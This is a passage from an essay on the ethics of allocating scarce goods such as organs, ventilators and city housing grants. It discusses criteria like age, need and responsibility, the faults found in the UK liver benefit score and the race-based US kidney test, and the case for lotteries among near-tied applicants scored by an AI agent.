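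A 70-year-old refused under this system may call it ageism. Persad and colleagues reply that everyone passes through different ages, so favouring the young treats people equally over their whole lives, unlike favouring one race or sex. This argument works well for someone who lives under the rule from birth, but less well for people who are already old when it comes in, because they had no priority at 25. The city or hospital can still tell them that they have had the years a younger patient stands to lose.

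These arguments don't apply easily to housing. Persad and colleagues designed their system for life-saving treatments that stay scarce, and a housing grant rarely decides whether someone reaches 70. The city could consider the harm that damp does to small children, but that harm is part of their need.

Allocation by waiting time gives an advantage to people with money, contacts and free time, who tend to hear about a scarce good sooner and reach the front of the queue faster. Well-off American patients have also joined several transplant lists at once. Persad and colleagues therefore call first come, first served flawed in practice. Emanuel and colleagues advised against it for covid care, according to *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The rule still looks relatively neutral, and the American Thoracic Society called it "a natural lottery" for intensive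 care beds. It also spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another.

Persad later allowed that a queue might be reasonable if its design prevented serious unfairness. The city could count waiting time from the day a family lost its home instead of the day it applied. That would help families who did not know about the scheme at first, though they would need some record of the date they lost their home.

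### Responsibility

Usefulness has little support as a general criterion. Persad and colleagues recall the criticism of Seattle's preference for parents and churchgoers, and allow usefulness to count only in special cases. For example, a health service might first vaccinate the workers who make the vaccine, or give priority to someone who once donated an organ. People disagree much more about those who helped cause their own need.

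Chan and three colleagues tested public opinion on responsibility as a criterion in two experiments, published in *Responsibility and Healthcare* (2024), edited by Davies, De Marco and colleagues. In the second, 445 people considered pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. One patient had never had a harmful habit. The other had drunk heavily, abused drugs or smoked, but had stopped after the diagnosis and now had the same prospects of recovery. On average, 67.6% of participants gave the kidney to the patient who had never had a harmful habit, about 29% chose to decide at random, and about 3% gave it to the other patient.

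The researchers also varied what the patients had known. About 71% of participants favoured the patient without the habit when both patients had known that it could damage their kidneys, 70% when both could easily have found out, and 62% when neither could easily have known. The drop fits the common view that people are less to blame for risks they had no way of knowing about. But a clear majority still passed over a patient who had no easy way to know, so many of them may have been reacting to the habit itself or to its part in causing the illness. They were not very confident that this was fair, since their answers averaged close to the middle of the scale when they were asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of the habit.

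Language models given similar cases usually prefer to choose at random, as Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*.

People who want responsibility to count argue that when one of two patients must lose, it is fairer for the loss to fall on the one who could have avoided needing help. They do not generally think a former drinker should go without a kidney that nobody else needs. A widely known rule that counts responsibility might also discourage risky habits, and a hospital that strays too far from local moral standards may lose the trust it needs to serve its patients.

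One argument against considering responsibility is that a kidney does as much good for a former drinker as for anyone else with the same prospects. Doctors also seldom know why someone started drinking, and finding out could require intrusive and demeaning questions. Critics told Chan and colleagues that it seems unjust to deny someone a kidney on grounds of responsibility without letting him defend himself. They replied that rationing, unlike punishment, doesn't require a trial, because a doctor can give a kidney to one patient without condemning the other. They suggested a general policy of presuming people responsible but letting them argue for exceptions.

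That presumption is the weakest part of their case. It would require a seriously ill person to prove that his drinking was not his fault, and patients who argue well would probably win more exceptions. The distinction between rationing and punishment may also mean little to him, since he would have had an equal chance of the kidney if nobody had held his past against him.

Responsibility can affect the city's decisions even if no one chose to make it a criterion. If a caseworker writes that a man "stopped paying his rent" but leaves out that his employer had cut his hours, an agent may give him a lower score, although he needs housing just as much. Unless the city is prepared to investigate such accounts and hear the applicant's side, it should tell the agent to ignore how people came to need help.

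### What the public accepts

In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) used a conjoint experiment to measure how much weight people give each criterion. A computer generates pairs of patient profiles with randomly chosen features, and participants pick one patient from each pair. Because the features are random, patients with a high chance of survival are on average no younger, and no more likely to have children, than patients with a low chance. If participants pick them more often, it must be because of their chance of survival. The difference in how often participants pick the two groups is called the average marginal component effect.

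The 1,998 participants, from an online panel in North America and Europe, had to decide which of two patients should get the only ventilator. They chose patients with an 80% chance of survival 29.9 percentage points more often than those with a 20% chance, which works out to roughly 64% of the time versus 34%. They chose 75-year-olds 28.3 points less often than 25-year-olds.

Other features counted for less. Having children raised a patient's chances by 9.4 points, vaccination by 7.7 and volunteer work by 3.8. Already being on a ventilator made no difference, although experts have argued a great deal about whether doctors may withdraw one.

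Participants also rated eight procedures from 1 ("not fair at all") to 6 ("very fair"):

| Who gets priority | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Patients most likely to survive | 5.0 |
| The youngest | 4.4 |
| Those who suffer most | 4.2 |
| Those with the best quality of life after recovery | 3.8 |
| Those likely to benefit others in future | 3.7 |
| Those who benefited others in the past | 3.3 |
| Those who arrived first | 3.3 |
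| Nobody: a random draw | 2.4 |

Participants' ratings and choices differed somewhat on disability. They rated priority for patients with better quality of life slightly above the midpoint of the scale, although that rule would give many disabled people low priority. But when they chose between individual patients, disability lowered a patient's chances of selection by only one point, a difference that could be random. Keßler and Krumpal take this as support for a norm against discrimination. However, their design deliberately separated disability from survival, and in real hospitals disabled patients are sometimes less likely to survive. People who ignore disability but give great weight to survival could therefore still turn away many disabled patients.

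An earlier survey found much more support for waiting lists. *How to fairly allocate scarce medical resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 1,267 people about donor organs, hospital beds in an epidemic, and joint replacements. For donor organs, 83.8% of lay people thought it fair to put the sickest first, and 69.5% thought a waiting list was fair. General practitioners rated prognosis highest, at 79.7%, followed by the sickest first, at 74.5%. The doctors' answers varied with which resource was scarce, while lay people's were very similar for all three. Both groups considered lotteries very unfair.

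Some of the difference between the surveys probably comes from the goods, since people expect to queue for a kidney but not for a ventilator in a disaster. Wording matters too. Persad points out that Krütli and colleagues defined the sickest as those who needed an organ "most urgently", and including need in the definition makes the principle sound more attractive. If an official asks residents whether housing should go to "those who need it most", almost everyone will agree, including people who would disagree about which of two families needs it more.

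In one experiment in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, scarcity lowered agreement with all the principles tested. Agreement fell most for first come, first served, while priority for the most serious cases kept the most support. A city that consults residents about its criterion should therefore tell them that 60 of the 100 applicants will get nothing.

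### What majority support is worth

A city can use surveys to learn which criteria people will resist, but surveys don't give a refused claimant a reason to accept the decision. Persad observes that when slavery was legal in the United States, many people would probably have denied slaves scarce medical care, and they would have been wrong. People who answer such surveys think about what would be fair rather than consulting other surveys.

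A majority may also be less reliable than its percentage suggests. The average age of Keßler and Krumpal's participants was 36, and the researchers suggest that older people might give more priority to older patients. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about who should receive a kidney. Participants weighed the same features differently, could change their minds, and sometimes lacked confidence in their decisions. Kube and colleagues' participants seem to have changed their priorities after seeing a few forecasts.

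Public opinion still deserves some weight. Persad thinks a principle's unpopularity can be a reason to re-examine it, and that a rule that provokes enough anger may not work in practice. Persad also discusses John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires officials to justify important decisions with reasons they can reasonably expect others to accept. By that standard, a hospital can tell a 75-year-old that the younger patient has had far less life, but not simply that most people would rather save someone younger.

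Persad also thinks that several systems can be reasonable, such as ones that give more or less priority to very young children, although selling places or awarding them by race or religion is never acceptable. The public has a better claim than the software supplier to choose between the reasonable systems. If the city's residents choose need over expected benefit after hearing the arguments, the mother of two has good reason to accept losing to the man leaving hospital, even though a grant would have done more for her. He would have no good reason to accept a rule that excluded psychiatric patients, however many residents voted for it.

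## Organ allocation formulas that were disputed and revised

After residents agree on a criterion, somebody still has to turn it into a number, which means choosing how far ahead to look and which records to use. These choices can change who loses out. In Britain, a score meant to give livers to the patients who would gain the most years of life gave low priority to many younger people. In the United States, a racial adjustment in a kidney test delayed the start of Black patients' waiting time.

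### The British liver score

Until 2018, regional systems in the UK gave priority to patients with the most severe liver disease. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, then set up a national scheme. It considered continuing to allocate by need, as well as two alternatives described by the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. Allocating by utility favours patients likely to live longest after a transplant, while allocating by benefit favours those who would gain the most extra days of life from it. NHS Blood and Transplant chose benefit, which reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life overall in a simulation described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*.

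The scheme ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as a patient's predicted survival over five years with the available liver, minus their predicted survival over the same period on the waiting list. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* Each time a liver becomes available, a computer scores the patients who match it, and the one with the highest score gets the first offer.

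The scheme does not cover livers from donors who died because their heart stopped. The nearest transplant centre gets these livers, and its doctors choose who receives them.

### How a five-year limit can reverse the order

The designers chose five years because they lacked data for longer periods. Suppose a 30-year-old woman whose liver is failing slowly and a 65-year-old man whose liver is failing fast both match the same donor. All the figures are invented.

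| Expected years of life | Woman, 30 | Man, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lifetime, with the transplant | 35 | 12 |
| Whole lifetime, without it | 6 | 1 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **29** | **11** |
| Next five years only, with the transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Next five years only, without it | 3.5 | 1 |
| **Five-year gain** | **1** | **3.5** |

The man gets the liver, even though the woman would gain far more life from it. Better surgery could hardly change this, because she would probably live for 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant. Her gain over those five years therefore cannot exceed 1.5 years, even if the transplant would let her reach 90.

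Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the limit also makes half of the formula almost useless. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so most groups can expect about 4.5 years out of the five. Patients' scores therefore differ mainly by how soon they would die without a liver. The score mostly measured need, although the service had chosen benefit over need.

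The service could still defend ranking these two patients by need, since the woman may live long enough for another liver to arrive. But it would have to do so openly, including to the people it asks to wait. Waiting can be terrible even for those who survive. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups, quotes one patient who waited more than three years, had a transplant at 39, and recalled having "No job. No social life." It adds that some people on the list reported suicidal thoughts.

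### How patients and researchers found the faults

A patient group warned the designers in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year cap would understate what younger patients stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues could not tell why nobody acted on the warning.

The Financial Times reported in November 2023 that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, had found out about the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew very little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, and saw how the score treated younger people. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal.

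BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Before the scheme, the gap had been about 40 days, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The patient groups also quote a 2024 modelling study in which some older patients who were too well to qualify for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients in urgent need.

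Researchers also found that the formula wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. For most of the first three years, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score. The designers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different data sources. Narayanan and colleagues think this may explain both the error and why it went unnoticed for so long, since finding it required running simulated patients through both models. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued for transparent algorithms that patients and doctors can easily understand.

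The five-year limit and the cancer error are faults in the calculation, because the service had promised to rank people by the life they would gain and did not. Better data could fix these faults but could not settle the complaints about the criterion. The patient groups wanted quality of life to count as well as survival. Trivedi said that patients found the age bias especially unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease, while older people had more often damaged their livers by drinking or in similar ways.

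Meredith also had a complaint about not being told. The service did plan to write to everyone on the list in 2018, and PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced* mentions age among the facts the score would use. But a patient can't tell from a list of facts whether her age helps or hurts her. She could learn that only by seeing how the score changed with her age.

### What the transplant service replied and changed

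According to the BBC, NHS Blood and Transplant replied that someone has to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives. Early evidence supports the second claim. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen.

Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, follows adults for a year after they joined the list:

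| Joined the list | Died or left the list because they got worse | Had a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17, before the scheme | 11% | 71% |
| 2018–19, first year of the scheme | 6% | 74% |
| 2020–21, first pandemic year | 12% | 61% |
| 2023–24 | 8% | 61% |

Deaths and removals remain somewhat lower than before the scheme, although a smaller share of patients now get a liver within a year. It is hard to say how much the score contributed to either change, because the scheme also began sharing livers nationally, which Narayanan and colleagues suspect helped patients in regions that had done badly. A fall in deaths overall does not answer Meredith's objection, because the average can improve while one group does worse.

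In October 2022 the service updated the estimates behind the score, aiming to correct the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it stopped considering whether patients without cancer were in hospital. It kept the five-year limit, and in April 2025 the patient groups were still asking for a longer one and for a published, peer-reviewed account of the calculation.

A review committee then drafted a more thorough redesign. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from September 2025, the committee recommended a simpler score based on need that would take quality of life into account and would not use age unadjusted. It also recommended an appeals process and a calculator for patients. So the service may openly adopt need as its criterion, after using a score that had mostly measured need since 2018.

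PSC Support, which represents people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, welcomed the plans but complained that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. The version of NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) that took effect in October lists only two changes, to the number of livers accepted at one time and to the rules for splitting a liver. Around the end of the year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is one of the researchers who had criticised the score in *The Lancet*.

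### Race in an American kidney test

American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR falls to 20 or below. This standard measure of kidney function uses a blood test to estimate how quickly the kidneys clear a waste product. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* explains that two widely used eGFR formulas included a term for Black patients, which researchers had based on population data. The term raised the estimate, so the same blood result could make a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than a white patient's.

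Using invented figures, suppose that the race term added 16%. A patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18 then scores about 21 and gets no waiting time. Her unadjusted estimate has to fall to about 17 before she qualifies. If that estimate falls by two points a year, she starts accruing waiting time nearly a year and a half later than a white patient with the same blood results.

Here too the main complaint was about the calculation. Kidney function and waiting time could remain the criteria, provided kidney function was estimated correctly. But people also objected on principle that race was affecting priority through a medical measurement, when few would have accepted it as a criterion. A patient who saw only the final estimate could not tell that her race had changed it.

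In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, and a formula without race followed in September 2021. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national transplant rules, barred race-based formulas from July 2022. But *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that the ban did not help Black patients already on the list, who kept their late starting dates.

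### Giving the waiting time back

OPTN's board voted unanimously in December 2022 to let these patients recover the waiting time they had lost. The policy, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*, took effect the following month, and transplant hospitals had a year to review their lists.

UNOS's *Implementation notice* told hospitals to identify their Black candidates, check whether each should have qualified sooner and apply for the correction, so patients did not have to discover the error themselves. Hospitals needed a record showing that the patient's estimated kidney function was above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it, according to OPTN's *FAQs about eGFR waiting time modifications*. They also had to write twice to every kidney candidate, regardless of race. In a sample letter from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance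 (2023), the hospital promises to search for old records with the patient's own doctor or dialysis centre and gives a number to call.

The American Kidney Fund says more than 21,000 people regained waiting time, an average of just over a year and a half each. It also cites research that linked the change to about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues also found a rise in Black patients' transplant rates. Their study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes could account for some of the rise.

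Results from one hospital show who missed out. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients who were eligible for a correction:

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received waiting time back | 109 |
| Hospital lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Those who received a correction gained 2.7 years on average, and one gained 21 years. Almost as many got nothing because the hospital did not have the right blood results on file, though some of them had probably lost just as much time. The policy also covered only people on the waiting list, so it could not help patients whose doctors had never referred them because the test made their kidneys look too healthy.

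When some patients moved up the queue, others moved back. Those others had done nothing wrong, but they had good reason to accept the change because part of their lead came from an error.

### Warning signs in a running formula

A city can start looking for similar faults in its housing agent by checking who gets refused. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants are under 25. If age had no connection with the scores, about 12 of the 20 would be refused on average. Chance alone would produce 15 or more refusals about one time in ten, so one such round proves little, but the same result several rounds in a row should worry the council. Eighteen refusals would happen by chance less than once in 500 rounds. Someone should investigate a result like that, although it might reflect a real difference in need.

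Collecting figures isn't enough if nobody has to act on them. The British monitoring report breaks down transplant rates by age, but the dispute still took years to produce a plan for a new score. OPTN's monitoring of the American change includes death rates by race and Black patients' chances of a transplant within six months. The council should decide in advance how large a gap will trigger an investigation and who will carry it out.

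The council can also change one fact in a file and check that the score moves in a sensible direction. Adding an eviction notice should not make an applicant look less needy, just as adding cancer should not have improved a patient's predicted survival. Because an agent's scores can vary when it rereads the same file, the council would need to repeat each test several times. It should also check whether any part of the score is nearly the same for everyone, as survival after a transplant was in Britain, because that part may affect who is chosen much less than the council has told applicants.

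Updates need testing as well. In September 2019 an update to the British kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared on the lists for particular livers. The service removed the change eight days later. A housing agent could change as suddenly if its supplier replaced the underlying model, so the council should keep a fixed set of old files and have the agent score them again after every update.

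The council will need the original records to correct any fault it finds, so it should keep every refused applicant's file as the agent read it, along with the score and the instructions in force that day. It can then rescore everyone and write to those it wrongly refused, without waiting for them to complain. It can't undo a winter that a family spent in a damp basement, but it can put them first for the next round of grants. PSC Support has asked for something similar in Britain, with extra priority for patient groups that the old score disadvantaged before the new one begins.

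## Deciding when to draw lots

Even with a faultless formula, the city would have 15 grants for the 45 families in the tie band. It could follow the scores anyway, look for some other difference between the families, or draw lots. Philosophers have good arguments for drawing lots, but survey respondents thought it a very unfair way to allocate ventilators and donor organs.

*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) describes one court that faulted people for not drawing lots and another that objected to a coin toss. In 1842 an American judge ruled against a man accused of helping to throw people out of an overcrowded lifeboat, because those aboard should have drawn lots. Much later, Michigan's supreme court reprimanded a judge for tossing a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. The public expects a family judge to look for reasons, and there usually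 are some, whereas nobody on the lifeboat had a stronger claim to be saved than anyone else.

### Two arguments for lots

The philosopher John Broome thinks that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. As Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) explain in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, a claim is a reason why fairness requires giving someone the good, and it can rest on need, merit or desert. Unlike a right, which settles by itself what must happen, a claim has to be weighed against other people's claims. A claim also differs from a benefit. If an allocator's only aim is to maximise benefit, it owes the losers nothing more once it has found the allocation that does so. On Broome's view, a person who loses still had a claim, and the allocator owes her something for it.

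If the good were money, the city could give twice as much to a family with twice the claim. It can't divide a kidney, or a grant that is useful only in full, but it can divide the chances of getting one. Broome calls a chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim, the next best thing to the good itself.

Most people would agree that two patients with equal claims to one kidney should have equal chances. Suppose one patient's claim becomes slightly weaker. Broome finds it implausible that her chance should drop from a half to nothing. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have a higher chance of winning but no guarantee.

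The political theorist Peter Stone defends lots for a different reason. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, he argues that every case for lots depends on what he calls their sanitizing effect. Because a draw uses no reasons, it can't use bad ones. An official who draws lots cannot favour a cousin, and an AI agent that does so cannot favour the applicant with the most articulate caseworker. But a draw also excludes good reasons, so Stone thinks lots are appropriate when the bad reasons they keep out outweigh the good ones, according to *The Luck of the Draw*, a review of his book of that name in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

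The reviewer agrees with Stone that Broome is wrong to treat a chance of getting the kidney as a surrogate for getting it. If a chance made up for not getting the kidney, the patient who lost should have had a greater chance than the one who won, and no allocator can arrange that. This is a strong objection to treating a chance as compensation, but a weaker one to the simpler idea that giving someone a real chance takes her claim seriously. The reviewer also thinks that a fair draw leaves some unfairness, because the loser has still suffered bad luck that she could not reasonably have avoided. The city may be right to hold the draw and still owe her some help afterwards.

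Applied in full, Broome's view would have the city put all 100 applicants into one weighted draw, so a family clearly above the cut could lose to one clearly below it. Stone thinks stronger claims should come first, and uses lots only to choose between people whose claims are equally strong. Both views support a draw inside the tie band. Broome could still object that the 30 applicants below the band get no chance. The city can reply that any grant they won would otherwise have gone to someone whose need was clearly greater.

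### Other ways to break a tie

Officials often prefer to break ties with some further fact about the people involved. *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting* (Jølstad and Gustavsson, 2023) cites a survey of 26 American state guidelines for pandemic care, about half of which included a tiebreaker. Suggested tiebreakers include age, being a health worker, arriving first and drawing lots. One ethicist proposed that when two patients need a liver equally and have waited equally long, it should go to the one less responsible for being ill.

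Jølstad and Gustavsson accept lots as a tiebreaker but reject the others. Suppose the council gives the 15 remaining grants to the families who have lived in the city longest. If length of residence matters, it is hard to see why the council ignored it when comparing these families with the 25 above them. If it matters too little to affect that comparison, it is hard to see how it can outweigh the case for a lottery, which is strongest when people's claims are equal.

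Councils tend to make a contentious criterion a tiebreaker so that it carries only a little weight, but in a wide tie band it carries a lot. Residence would decide 15 of the city's 40 grants, and a newcomer in the band would have no chance, however little separated her from a winner.

Jølstad and Gustavsson would include a hard-to-measure factor in the main criteria from the start, with a small weight, rather than use it only to break ties. Limiting it to ties could reduce the harm from measuring it badly, but they argue that leaving it out of the main criteria also puts people in the wrong order if it really matters. Their approach seems right, and it has the practical advantage of making the council defend the factor to all 100 applicants. Arrival time is a particularly poor tiebreaker because it brings back the advantage of families who hear about schemes early.

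If the council simply followed the scores, it would still be running a kind of lottery, because a second reading could reorder the band. But nobody would have set the odds, and they might not be equal. If the agent gives higher scores to well-written files, families with articulate caseworkers have better odds. Jain and colleagues argue that inconsistency among human judges is no substitute for a deliberate draw either. Judges often disagree about the same case, but social biases still concentrate the bad results on the same groups.

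### Waste

The most obvious objection to a lottery is that the good may go to someone who needs it less or would gain less from it. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagined a medicine that could save one person's life or another person's finger. A weighted lottery would sometimes save the finger, which Hooker thought would be very unfair to the person who died.

Jain and colleagues propose holding a draw only near the cut-off. The strongest claimants get the good outright, the weakest get nothing, and the rest enter a weighted lottery. They tested the idea on Swiss records of unemployed people who had received no help from employment programmes, so they could see how long each person stayed out of work without it. Their models predicted who would still be unemployed after a year. Among the quarter of people with the highest predictions, 63.3% were. When the researchers instead gave half of the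 places to the people with the highest predictions and drew the other half from those on either side of the cut-off, the share among those selected fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

About 44% of everyone in the records stayed unemployed for a year, so a lottery open to all of them would have been much more wasteful than the limited draw. The limited draw probably wasted so little because the models were poor at separating people near the cut-off. The agent's scores are also poor at separating people in the tie band, so a draw there should waste very little.

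Some people reject weighted lotteries because nobody can calculate exactly how strong a claim is. Jain and colleagues reply that this problem affects any method of ranking people. An agent that turns a file into a score of 71 has already estimated the strength of the claim, and a strict cut-off treats that estimate as much more exact than it is.

### Evasion

Another objection is that drawing lots lets officials avoid a decision they should make themselves. Keren and Teigen point out that people usually hold someone responsible only for results that person could have foreseen and controlled, and nobody controls how a coin lands. A mother who loses her grant in a draw may feel that no one at the council has made a decision about her.

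The council is still responsible for deciding to hold a draw and who enters it. If the reasons really are equal, choosing without a draw means giving one of them more weight than it deserves. The social theorist Jon Elster thought people often do this: "rather than accept the limits of reason, we prefer the rituals of reason." An AI agent makes the ritual very easy. It can write a sensible-looking paragraph about each of the 15 families it chooses from the 45, and the paragraphs will look just as sensible if it chooses a different 15.

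The objection is stronger when the council could have found out more. The mother whose file still shows wages from a job she lost does not belong in a draw if a phone call would show that she is among the neediest. Spending two more hours on each file in the band would take 90 hours, which seems reasonable when the result affects where families live. If further checks would then do little to distinguish between the families, the council has a good answer to the charge of evasion.

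A draw also isn't suitable for every uncertain decision. Jain and colleagues would not use one in a criminal trial, because a court judges each defendant on the evidence rather than comparing defendants' claims. For the same reason, the city should not draw lots to decide whether an applicant is eligible or lied on her form.

### When many deciders use similar models

Being refused by every employer is worse than being refused by one, because it can shut someone out of a profession. This is more likely when employers rank people in the same way. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 60 of the hundred largest American companies used the same supplier of automated hiring tools. Even if each company adjusts the supplier's model, they may all underrate the same people.

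Suppose three employers each have 15 interviews to offer, and the same 45 similar candidates apply to all three. If the employers use the same ranking, the same 15 people get three interviews each and the other 30 get none. If each employer holds its own draw, a candidate has a two-thirds chance of losing each one and a 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%, chance of losing all three. Only about 13 of the 45 candidates then get no interview, even though the employers offer the same number of interviews.

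Jain and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations in which each decider accepted a quarter of applicants. With more than two deciders, partial lotteries reduced the share of people refused everywhere by over 20%, while the people selected were only about 2% less suitable on average. The benefit can also grow over time. Someone who gets a training place today looks like a stronger candidate next year, so a small error in an early ranking can keep counting against the person who missed out.

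This argument is weaker for housing, because a family needs only one home. If the winners in one city withdraw from schemes elsewhere, their places go to families further down the list, even when every city uses the same agent. The argument is stronger for interviews, loans and training, which one person can keep winning.

### What people think of lotteries

People dislike leaving important choices to chance, even when they can't find a better way to choose. Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. Most of the experiments used a story in which a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man are badly hurt in a car crash that was his fault, and the hospital has only one free intensive care bed. One doctor would save the woman because she did nothing wrong, and another would save the man because he has longer to live.

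Of the students asked only to compare the reasons, 59% thought them equally strong. But in a separate group asked what the hospital should do, only 17% chose to toss a coin. The gap disappeared when the choice was between a play and a concert, so the students objected to using chance for something serious.

Their answers depended heavily on the wording. In another experiment with the same story, 30% were willing to "toss a coin", 67% to "use a random device" and 78% to "give an equal chance". Since the hospital could save only one patient, giving both an equal chance would have required something like a coin toss. Many students seem to have accepted the principle of equal chances but disliked picturing a doctor tossing a coin over two dying people.

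The students became more willing to accept a coin toss when they could see its purpose. The researchers changed the story so that both patients were middle-aged women and nobody was to blame. Students who read only this version rated the toss's acceptability at about 3 out of 10, but those who had just rated the original story gave it 5.5. In a story about a kidney, the toss's rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 when the doctor was related to one of the patients. That supports Stone's view that a draw is most useful for keeping out bad reasons.

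The largest study, *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025), compared a lottery with selection by a committee of doctors. In late 2020 and early 2021, 15,380 people in 14 countries read about a clinic with 500 doses of covid vaccine for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would put all the nurses' names in a container and draw 500. The other half read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and choose those they believed would benefit most. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the method was appropriate.

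Average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee. The committee scored higher in every country, although the difference in India could be due to chance. Agreement with the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India, and in most countries the most common answer was 0.

A smaller study seems to contradict this. In *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*, Yang, Melkonyan and Safra (2025) surveyed a panel of 301 people from 2020 to 2022 about two patients of different ages. They report that 17% favoured equal chances, 63% gave priority to the younger patient and 20% to the older one. They see this as strong support for weighted lotteries.

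The two studies addressed different questions. In the vaccine study, the lottery gave every nurse the same chance, whether a healthy 25-year-old or a 60-year-old with bad lungs, so anyone who thought need should count had a good reason to reject it. The description of the committee also suggested that doctors could tell which 500 of the 1,000 nurses would benefit most. Thomas and colleagues accept that the gap might have been smaller if participants had known how difficult that would be.

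Yang and colleagues treated respondents' answers as the chance each patient should get. These chances could be unequal, so a respondent could favour one patient without rejecting a lottery. That is much closer to Broome's proposal. But the 63% who favoured the younger patient may include people who would have given the older one almost no chance, so the figure alone doesn't show how many wanted a real lottery.

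Neither study described the city's plan, in which the agent's scores decide the clear cases and a draw decides the rest. The students' answers suggest that people would prefer this plan to a lottery for everyone, especially if the council showed them how close the scores were for families in the band. Describing the draw only as "equal consideration" might win even more support, but mainly because it would hide what happened.

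### What claimants think

The people in these studies were onlookers with nothing to lose, and there is less evidence about people who have entered a draw. The Health Research Council of New Zealand awards its Explorer Grants, for unusually novel research, partly by lottery. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed the applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Overall, 63% thought the lottery was acceptable for these grants, and 40% thought it would be acceptable for other kinds of grant.

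The answers varied with what had happened to the applicant, as Liu and colleagues show:

| Result | Lottery acceptable for these grants | Lottery acceptable for other grants |
|---|---|---|
| Won in the lottery | 18 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Lost in the lottery | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Turned down by the panel | 21 of 48 | 12 of 48 |

Winners were the most enthusiastic, as one would expect from the research on outcome favourability. The comparison includes only five people who lost in the lottery, whose views matter most here. The 48 whom the panel turned down may have objected to the panel as much as to the lottery.

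The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research, has also used a partial lottery for its small grants since 2022. Its chief executive told Times Higher Education that rejected applicants were more accepting of the result (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025). This is encouraging, though it comes from the head of the organisation running the scheme. The Academy later extended the trial to 2028, after finding that both applicants and winners had become more diverse (British Academy, *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025).

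Losing a draw may also hurt people's self-esteem less, since it doesn't reflect how well they made their case. But it could make them less willing to accept a later offer. Thomas and colleagues describe a study in which people imagined being passed over for a vaccine and then offered it later. They were 22% more likely to refuse it if the clinic had used a lottery than if they had no information about the method. Refusals were even higher when the clinic had put certain high-risk groups first.

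### Working out the chances

In the simplest version of the city's plan, the city awards 25 grants by score and the other 15 by an equal draw among the 45 families in the band, so each of those families has a one in three chance.

The council may have some evidence about which families in the band have stronger claims, even though it can't rank them reliably. Jain and colleagues suggest training several similar models and weighting each person by the share of models that would select them. The council could do something similar by having its agent read all the files many times. If 15 of the families in the band finish among the top 40 in half of the readings, and the other 30 do so in a quarter, the council could give each family in the first group twice the chance of each family in the second.

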